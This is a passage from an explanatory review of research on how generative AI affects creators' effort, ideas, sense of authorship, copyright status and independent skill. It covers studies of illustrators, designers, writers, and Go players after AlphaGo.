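| Nothing | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Chatted freely | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

Only the questions and the rewriting raised quality significantly above that of people working alone. Rewriting produced the highest average quality but the least varied ideas. People in that group typed an idea of at most ten words, and the AI expanded it. Maier and colleagues read 20 of those conversations closely and found that in 90% of them, the person had simply accepted the result. The raters may also have mistaken fuller descriptions for better ideas.

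The AI's questions led people to do more work themselves. One participant had proposed using a car's cameras for video calls. The AI pointed out that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, and the participant then thought of using them to detect threats. This is a clear case of inspiration because the person came up with the new use. The AI's suggestions mostly led people to add details that it had already proposed.

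The value of writing something yourself is clearest when the finished text isn't the main goal. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) studied gratitude writing, an exercise meant to improve well-being. Its 401 participants wrote either a thank-you letter or a private reflection with help from GPT-4o. For some, the AI offered to continue the sentence whenever they paused for a second. For others, it suggested no text, but after 20 seconds of inactivity it asked a question, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby.

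People who got questions claimed more ownership for themselves, on a slider from "me" to "AI", than people who got sentence completions. A separate questionnaire about ownership showed no difference, so the effect may be small. People found the sentence completions easier to use, and their positive feelings rose more with them.

People accepted about 12% of the completions in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted more felt less ownership, but people who cared less about the letter might also have accepted more. Rejected text could still help in ways that an adoption score would not measure. One participant explained, "I didn't take the suggested text, but it spurred my thought process."

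### The case for writing your own account first

A person who revises an AI draft has the final say over the text, but their judgment may not be independent of the draft. Fourie (2026) makes this argument about scholars in *Writing Is Not Thinking*. He imagines a historian with two possible explanations for her archival findings, one familiar and one new. If she asks an AI for a draft before putting the problem into her own words, she will probably get a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can change anything in it, but she is now judging her changes against a finished text instead of building an account from the archive.

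Fourie describes two ways in which this could lead her astray. The AI's draft may become the standard by which she judges everything else:

perceived quality = true quality + bonus for resembling the AI's draft + random error

Suppose the familiar explanation deserves a 6 and the new one a 7. If resembling the draft adds 1.5 to the familiar one's score and 0.2 to the new one's, she rates them 7.5 and 7.2 and picks the weaker explanation. Asking for more versions won't necessarily help, because the same bonus distorts how she ranks them all. Fourie expects the bonus to be larger for authors who are unsure of their argument.

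An author with an AI draft may also stop too soon, because she now has a plausible manuscript where making no effort once left her with a blank page. Suppose another attempt would take 4 units of effort today and improve the piece by 5 units later. A patient author would go ahead. An author who values later benefits at 70% would count the improvement as 3.5, less than the effort, and keep the draft. Stopping early isn't always a mistake, since someone who starts with a good draft has less reason to keep searching. Fourie claims only that people will stop earlier than they would on reflection.

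His remedy is to write down the question, the main claim, the evidence, the causes and the remaining doubts in rough notes before asking the AI for any prose. The author can then judge the AI's draft against those notes. A novelist could do the same with a page on what the book is meant to be.

Fourie accepts AI drafting and discloses that he used AI to help draft the article. Faster drafting lets an author test more versions of an argument. An author with 40 hours who needs seven to write each version and one to check it can try five versions. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the author can try 20. He expects researchers writing in a second language to gain the most, because producing English prose is a heavy burden for them, whatever the quality of their evidence.

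It is unclear how well writing first would protect anyone, and Fourie acknowledges that nobody has tested either mechanism on scholars. The nearest evidence he cites is an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people, in which a writing assistant's suggestions favored one side of a public question. People who saw the suggestions ended up about 0.4 points closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and warning them beforehand made no measurable difference. He also cites a persuasion study by Barron and Fries that somewhat weakens the case for his remedy. People who reasoned privately before hearing an advisor's story were only slightly harder to persuade, and the difference could have been chance.

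The car experiment suggests that a token attempt isn't enough. People whose ideas the AI rewrote had also started with their own, but ten words gave them little to compare with the AI's version.

### Who gets the credit

In Jo and Raghavan's story trial, even people who had kept most of an AI draft tended to describe the result as theirs. Other people may see it differently, and so may the writers themselves if asked in a different way. In experiments with postcards to a friend, Draxler and colleagues found that people didn't consider themselves authors of AI-written text, yet were less likely to acknowledge the AI than to acknowledge a human helper. They call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

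He, Houde and Weisz (2025), who summarize those experiments in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something for work with a partner, randomly assigned to be either a colleague or an AI. The employees then divided the credit for various contributions on a scale from −3 (the employee was the sole author) to +3 (the partner was the sole author), with zero meaning equal authorship.

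| What the partner did | Credit if a colleague | Credit if an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.15 | −2.74 |
| Added new ideas | −0.79 | −1.03 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| Turned the person's notes into finished prose | +0.17 | −0.04 |
| Wrote most of the text | +1.19 | +0.59 |
| Wrote all of the text | +2.70 | +2.05 |

The AI usually got less credit than a colleague for the same work, although the differences for new ideas and for turning notes into prose could be due to chance. People also gave more credit for changing the content than for improving its form. When the person supplied the notes and the AI wrote the prose, people on average rated the two as almost exactly equal authors. Many of Jo and Raghavan's participants divided the work in a similar way, if they gave the AI their outline.

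These were imagined cases, and nearly a third of the respondents developed, designed or studied generative AI for a living. The scale also puts the person and the AI on a single line, so any credit the AI loses has to go to the person.

Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked about the author and the assistant separately. Their 602 participants read about someone who had a little, a moderate amount or a lot of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how participants judged the person's authorship, but whether it came from a person or an AI did not. Participants gave an AI assistant less credit than a human one for the same help, though. The credit they withheld from the AI seems to have gone to nobody, rather than to the author.

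### What US copyright law requires

Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. A person can therefore think of everything important in a story and still not own the words. The U.S. Copyright Office applied this principle to AI in a January 2025 report. According to its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

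Someone who only asks for a draft doesn't meet that test. The report, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), concludes that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control". The Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a robed figure. The prompt left many details open, including any clothes beneath the robe, and the image generator filled them in.

Repeated prompting does not by itself earn someone copyright in the output. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the Office treats it as a "sweat of the brow" argument, a claim to copyright based on hard work, which the Supreme Court rejected long before generative AI. Authors who use AI as an aid keep any protection they would otherwise have, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*.

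If the writer with the story about Marta submitted the AI's story unchanged, their prompt wouldn't make them its author. If they gave the AI a story they had already written and asked it to tidy the grammar, copyright would still cover their own writing wherever it remained recognizable. If they heavily rewrote the AI's draft, copyright could cover their creative changes but not the passages they left alone. The adoption score makes a similar distinction by counting wording from users' prompts as their own. But the Office sets no percentage, so no score could determine whether someone had done enough to count as an author.

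Court rulings since the report have settled that an AI can't be the author of a work to which no person contributed creatively. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system as the sole author, and conceded that it had no human creative contribution. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, as Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026* (2026). The case left open the harder question of how much a person has to contribute.

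A case in Colorado may decide whether long and careful prompting can count as authorship. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued, arguing that his extensive work with Midjourney made him the author. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office says applicants must limit their claim to what they contributed themselves. As of July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared, Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal. If he loses, people who work as he did will own only what they add or change themselves.

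## How AI changes the effort creators put into a work

How much a person adds to an AI draft depends on how long they keep working on it. An artist who has a decent picture after ten minutes can submit it as it is or spend two more hours improving it. AI affects that choice by changing how much the artist gains from the extra two hours.

Let Q(t) be a picture's quality after t minutes of work, and Q′(t) the quality that one more minute adds. If the artist values each point of quality at v and each minute of their time at c, it makes sense to carry on as long as

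v × Q′(t) > c

The artist stops once Q′(t), the rate at which the picture is improving, falls to c ÷ v, however good the picture already is. So if AI supplies most of the quality in the first few minutes and leaves less to gain afterward, the artist will stop sooner, even if they care about quality as much as before.

### An experiment that recorded artists at work

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, tested this on 219 professional and student artists recruited through Chinese social media, a freelancing site and art schools. Most were at the start of their careers. Their average age was about 23, and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design.

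In an experiment run in August and September 2024, each artist made two illustrations on the same day for passages from well-known novels, with a limit of 150 minutes for each. Everyone made the first without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, an image generator comparable to Midjourney, after half an hour of instruction and practice. The other 51 worked without AI again as controls, which shows how much a second picture differs just because the artist is tired or has warmed up.

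The artists recorded their screens or desks, and Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. At least five experts rated each snapshot from 0 to 100 without knowing who had made the picture or whether AI was involved. No expert saw two stages of the same picture. The recordings of 146 artists were usable.

With AI, the average rating rose quickly and then nearly leveled off, whereas without AI it climbed for most of the session, slowing slightly over time. Artists using AI averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a level that took 60 minutes without it. By 60 minutes, another 15 minutes with AI added no detectable quality, while pictures made without AI kept improving until about 120 minutes. Pictures made with AI were rated far higher at first, but the gap narrowed, and after 90 minutes it was small enough to be due to chance.

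Part of the early gap probably reflects how finished the pictures looked. After 15 minutes an unaided illustration may still be a rough sketch, whereas an image generator produces a detailed picture immediately. We can therefore infer from a rating of 53 how quickly AI can render a scene, but not whether it gave the artist a better idea.

Access to AI reduced the time artists spent by an average of 24 minutes relative to the change in the control group. Without AI, artists most often worked up to the time limit. With AI, many still did, but a second cluster finished at around 60 minutes, where the AI curve flattened.

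### One stopping rule, two stopping times

The figures below are invented, except that each curve reaches 53 points when the real one did.

| Minutes worked | Quality without AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 53 |
| 30 | 37 | 59 |
| 45 | 46 | 63 |
| 60 | 53 | 65 |
| 75 | 58 | 66 |
| 90 | 62 | 67 |
| 105 | 65 | 68 |
| 120 | 67 | 68 |

A patient artist stops after the first 15 minutes that add fewer than 3 points. The artist stops at 120 minutes without AI, with a picture worth 67 points, and at 60 minutes with AI, with a picture worth 65. Using AI saves the artist an hour but results in a slightly worse picture, even though the AI curve is higher throughout.

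A less patient artist stops when 15 minutes of work add fewer than 5 points. This artist finishes after 90 minutes with 62 points when working alone, and after 45 minutes with 63 points when using AI. AI therefore raises the quality of this artist's work by one point, although it lowered the quality of the more patient artist's work and neither artist changed their rule for when to stop.

The real artists behaved roughly like this. When the previous 15 minutes had added 10 fewer points, an artist was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop. This relationship was much the same with and without AI, so Chen and colleagues conclude that artists applied the same stopping rule to a different curve.

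Their estimates leave some room for doubt, however. Among artists with access to AI, the fitted chance of stopping after 15 minutes without improvement rose from about 10% on the first picture to 17% on the second. Among controls, it rose from 11% to 12%. The rise for the AI group could be due to chance, but if it is real, those artists had become more willing to stop at any given rate of progress. A few artists also stopped just after a big improvement, mostly in the AI task, as if they had reached a level they were aiming for.

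### Whether stopping early made the pictures worse

The final quality of pictures was on average 0.15 standard deviations higher when creators had access to AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). There were fewer poor pictures with AI and more very good ones.

Individual results varied more. Of the artists with access to AI, 77% spent less time on their second picture than on their first, about 64% got a higher rating, and 36% got a lower one. Chen and colleagues interpret the 36% as people for whom AI's effect on motivation outweighed its help, but the comparison doesn't establish this. An artist's ratings vary from one picture to the next anyway, and about half would have done worse the second time if AI had made no difference.

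Among artists using AI, those whose ratings fell were only somewhat more likely to have cut their time than those whose ratings improved (about 83% versus 73%). The overall pattern of changes in time and quality differed from the control group's, so AI had some effect. But final quality had almost no correlation with time spent among AI users, while each extra ten minutes of work without AI was associated with a score about 0.3 points higher.

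AI also weakened the link between skill and results. In the control group, artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among AI users, the correlation was 0.13. Chen and colleagues suggest that drawing technique matters less when AI does the drawing. If that is right, AI might also reduce the incentive to spend years learning to draw, but a one-day experiment can't test this.

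### Lost motivation or a sensible use of time

Chen and colleagues describe the early stopping as a loss of motivation, but they infer this from when people stopped. In the formula above, an artist stops early if they care less about the picture (a lower v), or if they care just as much but see less to gain from continuing (the same v and a lower Q′(t)). We can't determine which happened from the stopping times alone.

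The flat curve supports the kinder interpretation, because if another hour with the AI adds almost nothing, an artist loses very little by spending it on a second commission or with their family. The artist's share of that one picture may be smaller, but they could still contribute more over the year if they spend the time on other work of their own. The experiment gave participants no other picture to start, so it doesn't show what they would do with the 24 minutes.

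The rewards complicate this, because only eight pictures per task won prizes, the largest of which was 10,000 yuan, 100 times the basic payment. A few extra points might be worth nothing to an artist in the middle of the field but a lot to one near the top. Even if the average curve looks flat, a few artists could have found something much better in the second hour, and those who left early had no way to learn whether they would have.

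*Artists' Dilemma* (2026), an article about the experiment in the University of Hong Kong magazine *HKU Bulletin*, calls stopping early a "rational trade-off". But it also quotes Jie Gong, one of the researchers, as saying that AI "encourages people to settle for 'good enough'". Gong is worried about excellence, and the larger share of high-rated pictures in this experiment is some evidence against that worry.

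A further experiment could separate the two explanations by requiring a random half of AI users to work for the full 150 minutes. If their pictures were no better than the other half's, stopping early would look sensible. Much better pictures would mean that people who stopped early had misjudged what they could still achieve, or hadn't cared enough to try.

It is also unclear how far the curve would apply to other tools. Chen and colleagues argue that it has to flatten, because if excellent work still takes as long as before, a faster start leaves less improvement to make in the remaining time. But a newer tool that made details easier to fix, or raised the best quality an artist could reach, might keep the curve rising for longer.

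### When people only believe that AI did the creative work

For the illustrators, AI changed what an extra hour could achieve and also did much of the creative work. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, isolated the second change by varying only a label.

Nikolova and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands in early 2025. Participants read that many people don't drink enough water and agreed to judge three slogans for a health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a random half read that AI-powered marketing software had written them, and the rest read that a marketing professional had. Participants rated how meaningful the task felt, from 1 to 7, before and after judging the slogans. At the end, they could offer a slogan of their own, and about 26% did. The researchers used whether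 people offered a slogan as their measure of voluntary effort.

The table gives the effect of the AI label compared with the human one.

| | Change in meaning (7-point scale) | Share of people offering a slogan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.5 percentage points (not significant) |
| Netherlands | −0.07 (not significant) | −4.4 percentage points |
| Both together | −0.09 | −3.4 percentage points |

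(The combined figures leave out the survey weights behind the US ones, so they aren't simple averages of the two countries.)

The effect on meaning is tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations, and shows up only when the two countries' samples are combined. The effect on effort is more substantial. The share of people who offered a slogan fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' own summary, describes the effects as similar in both countries. That is fair for meaning, but the effort result comes mainly from the Dutch sample. The American result offers little support for the Dutch one but doesn't contradict it, because the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

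People also rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. They presumably saw more room for improvement, yet fewer tried to improve on what they had read. The stopping rule alone doesn't easily explain this. Perhaps people feel less need to come up with their own ideas once a machine has done the creative part.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Abel and Johnson, whose work Nikolova and colleagues summarize, showed 654 Americans the same short story and told some that ChatGPT had written it. Participants could then copy text to earn the ending. Those who believed the story was by AI typed about 19% more words in a minute. But only people who had chosen to continue did the typing, and copying text to find out what happens takes a different kind of effort than inventing a slogan. Neither experiment had people work with an AI, so neither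 shows how an illustrator feels after a month of correcting generated pictures.

### Whether people still enjoy the work

In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025) gave 225 university students a creative writing task, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT made the results more creative and the task less difficult, particularly for students whose first language wasn't English. Students also found the task less enjoyable and less valuable when they used ChatGPT. For those who write mainly for pleasure, the lost enjoyment could matter more than the gain in creativity.

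Much seems to depend on which part of the work is left to the person. Hosanagar and Ahn warn that a passive role in the early creative stages can lower both people's satisfaction and the quality of their work. In three experiments that Nikolova and colleagues describe, Zhang and Amos asked people to imagine doing creative work in various ways. Participants judged both prompting an AI and repairing its output to be less meaningful than doing everything themselves, largely because they expected less freedom and less use of their skills. However, people may react more strongly to imagined jobs than to real ones.

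First reactions may not last, either. Noy and Zhang, also cited by Nikolova and colleagues, gave professionals ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks and found that it raised their job satisfaction, but the gain was gone two weeks later. A loss of enjoyment might also fade, which a study of a single session can't test.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

If creators put less effort into each piece, they may also get less practice. To test whether this harms their abilities, researchers let people use AI and then take it away. The participants' work should then be compared with that of people who never had AI. If it drops only to that group's level, the drop reflects the loss of the tool's help rather than a loss of skill.

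In *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026), 196 students first improved a product and then invented one without AI. Those who used ChatGPT freely on the first task produced more creative solutions than students working alone, but on the second task the two groups did about equally well. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports the same return to baseline over a longer period. It followed 61 students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, and tested them without it on days 7 and 30. The ChatGPT users' ideas remained unusually similar to one another even after they stopped using it, though this result needs repeating because the study had so few students.

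The largest of these creativity experiments found no significant harm from ready-made answers, but some harm from coaching. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two tests using GPT-4o, with 1,100 people in total. In the first, people had two minutes to think of creative uses for an object such as a tire or a shoe. For three rounds, they saw either seven AI-written ideas, seven AI-written strategies for finding ideas, or nothing. After a minute playing the video game Snake, everyone tried a new object without help.

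People who had seen ideas were then about as original as those who had worked alone throughout. People who had seen strategies were less original, and their ideas were more alike. The number of ideas didn't differ detectably between the groups.

The second test used word puzzles in which the solver has to find one word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had received the AI's answers in earlier rounds later did about as well on their own as people who had received no help. The share of puzzles solved was 10.6 percentage points lower among those who had received hints (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

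Surprisingly, coaching did more damage than giving people the answer, even though the AI's questions had improved people's ideas in the car experiment. The form of the help may explain this. Kumar and colleagues showed a fixed block of advice that took time to read, and they acknowledge that it may have tired or overloaded participants. A conversation that responds to a person's own idea might work differently. The study's final test also came minutes after the help, so it is weak evidence of how a year with a chatbot would affect a novelist's skills.

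Research outside creative work gives more reason to worry that AI reduces effort. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's performance while they had it, but once it was removed, they did significantly worse and gave up more often. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and don't get the experience of working through difficulties. Writers who come to expect immediate text might likewise become less willing to work through a difficult chapter, but results from math and reading tasks aren't direct evidence of that.

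In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. They scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterward, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They also said they enjoyed learning more.

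The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Access to AI was randomly assigned, but how students used it was not, so those who used it as a tutor may simply have been keener to learn. The tests also measured knowledge of a topic, not the ability to write a good story.

Wong and Qiu told a third group of students to come up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them. On the first task, this group did no better than students working alone, while students who used ChatGPT freely, mostly by asking it for solutions, did best. On the second task, which all the students did without ChatGPT, the third group was more creative than both other groups. This offers some support for Fourie's advice to write your own account before asking for a draft, and it suggests that the benefit may not appear in the piece a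 person is working on at the time.

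## Whether creators who adopt AI produce more and better work

The case that AI inspires creators is strongest among people who use it regularly in their own practice. An artist who uses an image generator for six months has time to learn what it does badly, or to try ideas that would once have taken too long. An experiment that lasts an afternoon is too short to show these effects. Studies of hobby artists, office workers and professional designers mostly find that people produce more work or better-rated work with AI, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from the person.

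### Artists who took up image generators

Much of the early evidence comes from *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024). Zhou and Lee followed more than 53,000 artists on one of the largest art-sharing sites, including about 5,800 known AI users. The site encourages artists to disclose AI use with tags, so they searched titles and tags for terms such as "Midjourney" and "Stable Diffusion". They also counted anything posted in the site's AI art communities as AI work. They dated each artist's adoption of AI from the first such picture the artist posted.

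These artists chose to use AI, so Zhou and Lee used difference-in-differences to compare them with other artists on the site. Adopters posted about 7 more pictures in the month they adopted AI and 15 more in the month after. Their output then fell but stayed above its earlier level. Zhou and Lee estimate an overall increase of 25%.

Output was bound to look high in the first month, because artists are identified as adopters only when they post something. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* leaves out the adoption month for a similar reason when it compares authors' output before and after adoption. It also counts titles with substantial AI text separately from an author's other titles, whereas Zhou and Lee's figure covers everything an artist posted.

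A 25% rise in output increases the total human contribution only if the artist's own share of the work, averaged across all their pictures, stays above 80% (1 ÷ 1.25). Zhou and Lee didn't measure that share. An artist who mostly typed short prompts and posted the results would fall well below 80%.

Audiences did respond better to adopters' pictures. The share of views that led someone to mark a picture as a favorite rose from 2% to 3% by the sixth month, with no clear difference in the first three. Artists may have needed that time to learn to use the tool or to pick its best pictures. But some adopters may also have started posting in AI art communities, where viewers presumably like AI art more than most people do.

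Adopters' work mostly became less novel. Zhou and Lee had an AI model describe what each picture showed, then measured how much the description differed from those of earlier pictures. On average, adopters' subjects became less novel. Peak novelty, which reflects their most unusual subjects, rose slightly, but the increase was only marginally significant. Visual style became less novel both on average and at its peak, perhaps because artists found a look they liked and kept using it.

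Selection remains a concern, since a burst of enthusiasm might lead an artist both to try AI and to post more pictures. Zhou and Lee tested for this and also compared adopters with a group whose earlier history closely matched theirs. The results held up, which makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### More pictures or better ideas

Making more pictures can raise an artist's peak novelty even if AI contributes no good ideas. Suppose each picture is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 for novelty. If the artist makes 10 pictures in a month, the expected average score is 50 and the expected highest score is about 91. With AI, the artist makes 20 pictures, but each scores 3 points lower than it would have without AI. The expected average falls to 47, but the expected highest score rises to about 92.

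In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) used data on 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023 to match AI users with similar artists who hadn't adopted it. They compared the pictures' subjects rather than their style, because the artist usually chooses the subject while the AI determines much of the style.

Frontier works are the pictures whose subjects are furthest from what everyone else has made. If each picture were a pin on a map of possible subjects, the frontier works would be the pins holding in place a rubber band stretched around them all, though the real calculation isn't limited to two dimensions. AI users began to pull ahead in frontier works after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022. Unlike the first version of Midjourney, it was an open model that artists could adapt to niche subjects.

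Zhou and colleagues then recalculated the results as if AI users had made only as many pictures as non-users. AI users' average lead of 2.2% in frontier works became a deficit of 2.1%. Any given picture by an AI user was therefore less likely to be new, but AI users made enough pictures to come out ahead. There was no evidence that AI improved their ideas, though it allowed them to try more.

The additional frontier works still fit the definition of inspiration, since the artists would not otherwise have made them. But the AI seems to have helped mainly by letting artists make pictures faster. That could help an artist with many ideas and little free time more than suggesting another idea would.

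The gains also reached more people over time. Among AI users, the top tenth of artists made about 35% of frontier works before image generators arrived and about 23% by late 2023, while the same share among non-users stayed above 30%. Artists who had explored a wide range of subjects before adopting AI hardly increased their output afterward, and they seem to have kept their old rate of novel work. The big increases in output came from artists who had explored a narrower range.

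The artists were mostly hobbyists, and matching can't account for every difference between those who chose AI and those who didn't. A picture's distance from other pictures also doesn't measure its quality. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso's combination of Western and African art, which was valuable but might not have counted as a frontier work.

### Employees given ChatGPT for a week

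*How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 employees of a Chinese technology consulting firm in August 2023. A randomly chosen half received ChatGPT accounts for just over a week and used them an average of about 34 times. Nobody in the other half reported using ChatGPT.

Supervisors who didn't know about the experiment rated each employee's creativity over the week. Employees with ChatGPT averaged 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for the others. Two outside raters also judged employees' written suggestions for protecting privacy at work. The differences were much smaller, at 3.11 versus 2.78 for novelty and 3.15 versus 2.87 for usefulness. Perhaps supervisors mistook employees' higher output for creativity.

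Sun and colleagues expected ChatGPT to help most when people used metacognitive strategies, which means planning a task, checking whether the plan is working, and changing it if not. For example, people who notice a gap in their knowledge can ask ChatGPT to fill it, or if they notice they are tired, they can give it a routine task and take a break.

The results partly support this. Among employees who used these strategies a lot, ChatGPT raised "cognitive job resources", which include useful information and opportunities to switch tasks or rest, by about one point on a five-point scale. Among employees who used the strategies less, the increase was about a quarter of a point and could have been due to chance. People with more of these resources were rated more creative, so ChatGPT's indirect benefit to creativity was statistically significant only for the more reflective employees.

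However, the indirect benefit accounts for only 0.14 points of the 0.84-point gain in supervisors' ratings, after adjusting for other differences. The rest of that gain didn't detectably depend on employees' strategies, so less reflective employees may have benefited too. The outside raters' novelty scores fit the theory better, because the rest of the gain in those scores was larger for reflective employees. Employees reported their strategies after a week with or without ChatGPT, which could have affected their answers. Sun and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis.

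The ratings don't show where the ideas came from. ChatGPT may have taken over dull work and left employees more time to think of their own ideas. It may also have supplied the ideas, and some employees may even have asked it to write their privacy suggestions.

### Designers who gained ideas but lost time

Two experiments in *Information Systems Research* separate coming up with a design from carrying it out. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, Hou, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned designers to receive an image generator for the ideas stage, the execution stage, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work from 1 to 7 after each stage.

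In the first experiment, 192 students made a poster for a rural county in China, using an early version of Stable Diffusion. The 84 design students served as experts and the rest as novices. At the ideas stage, AI raised novelty by 76% for the students as a whole, with no clear difference between experts and novices. The increase was about one point on the seven-point scale, and the percentage was large because the ratings without AI were very low.

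Experts who had AI only at the execution stage took 57% longer than experts without it and showed no significant gain in creativity. Novices who had AI only at this stage improved their posters more than novices without it and took about the same time. But experts' and novices' gains differed clearly only in the posters' complexity, so the experts may have gained some novelty that the experiment was too small to detect.

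In the second experiment, a field experiment, 120 working designers entered a real competition to advertise a farm product from a low-income area. Those with AI used the more capable Midjourney V6.1. The table compares each group with the designers who had no AI.

| When designers had AI | Novelty after the ideas stage | Improvement in novelty during execution | Minutes spent on ideas | Minutes spent on execution |
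|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas stage only | +2.71 | −1.08 | +12 | −1 (not significant) |
| Execution stage only | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.60 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) | +15 |
| Both stages | +2.64 | −1.05 | +13 | +7 (not significant) |

Designers who had AI for their ideas started far ahead and then lost part of their lead, perhaps because they had less room to improve. Over both stages, they finished about 1.6 points ahead of designers without AI. Final novelty was almost the same whether designers had AI at both stages or only for ideas. A professional who wants a more original advertisement might therefore do well to explore ideas with AI and then finish the work without it.

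Hou and colleagues attribute the experts' difficulties to expertise fixation, the tendency to stick with a practiced method even when a better one is available. In earlier research they cite, most expert chess players chose a familiar five-step solution over a less familiar one that took three steps. A designer who always sketches, refines the lines and then adds color may likewise struggle with a tool that produces a finished picture all at once.

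Screen recordings give some support to this explanation. Professionals who had AI only for execution averaged 16.3 revisions, compared with 13.0 for those without AI. The execution group also said the work departed from their usual routine, while those who used AI only for ideas reported no significant change. But experts may revise more because they see flaws that a novice would miss, or because an image generator makes small corrections difficult. If so, a tool that makes corrections easier would help more than asking designers to change their habits.

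Some evidence suggests that AI inspires creators at the ideas stage. Professionals with AI tried an average of 3.7 ideas, while those without it tried 1.9, although most in both groups kept only one. Those with AI also spent longer on this stage, whereas the illustrators in Chen and colleagues' experiment stopped earlier when they had AI. But the experts rated pictures that Midjourney had helped to make, so part of the gain in novelty must come from its ideas and rendering. The ratings don't measure the designer's contribution separately.

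*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a newer experiment with teams, found a similar pattern. It compared teams without AI to teams that had it while searching for ideas, while selecting among them, or throughout. Access during the search raised rated creativity by 0.49 points, and access throughout raised it by 0.48. Teams with access only during selection scored 0.13 points higher than teams without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Originality made up 70% of the creativity score, so choosing better among existing ideas might not have raised it much.

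### Go players who learned from AI

Professional players of the board game Go are a clearer case of people improving their own work, because they have to choose their own moves during a match. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Similar programs soon became available, and players began using them to study and to review their games.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used another strong program, KataGo, to judge each move:

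move quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the AI's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If the AI's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the score is 97. Quality had changed little in 66 years but rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

After AlphaGo, players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move that made a game differ from every recorded game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterward, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap shrank to about 0.09.

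Memorizing the AI's moves can't fully explain the improvement. About 60% of players' moves differed from the AI's first choice, and those moves improved too. Players also replied better when an opponent did something the AI wouldn't have done, and they played better later in the game, when the position was almost certainly one nobody had seen before. They seem to have learned something about how to judge a position.

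*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, reports that after AlphaGo arrived, Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while their peers in the Korean army who had no access did not. This comparison was not randomized.

The increase in novelty may have been smaller and briefer than it first appeared. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of opening moves changed abruptly around 2018, but the pace of change has since returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, whereas Japanese players had invented radically different ones in the early 1930s without computers. Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves of each game, so players may have found new continuations within familiar openings.

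### How far the Go result applies to art

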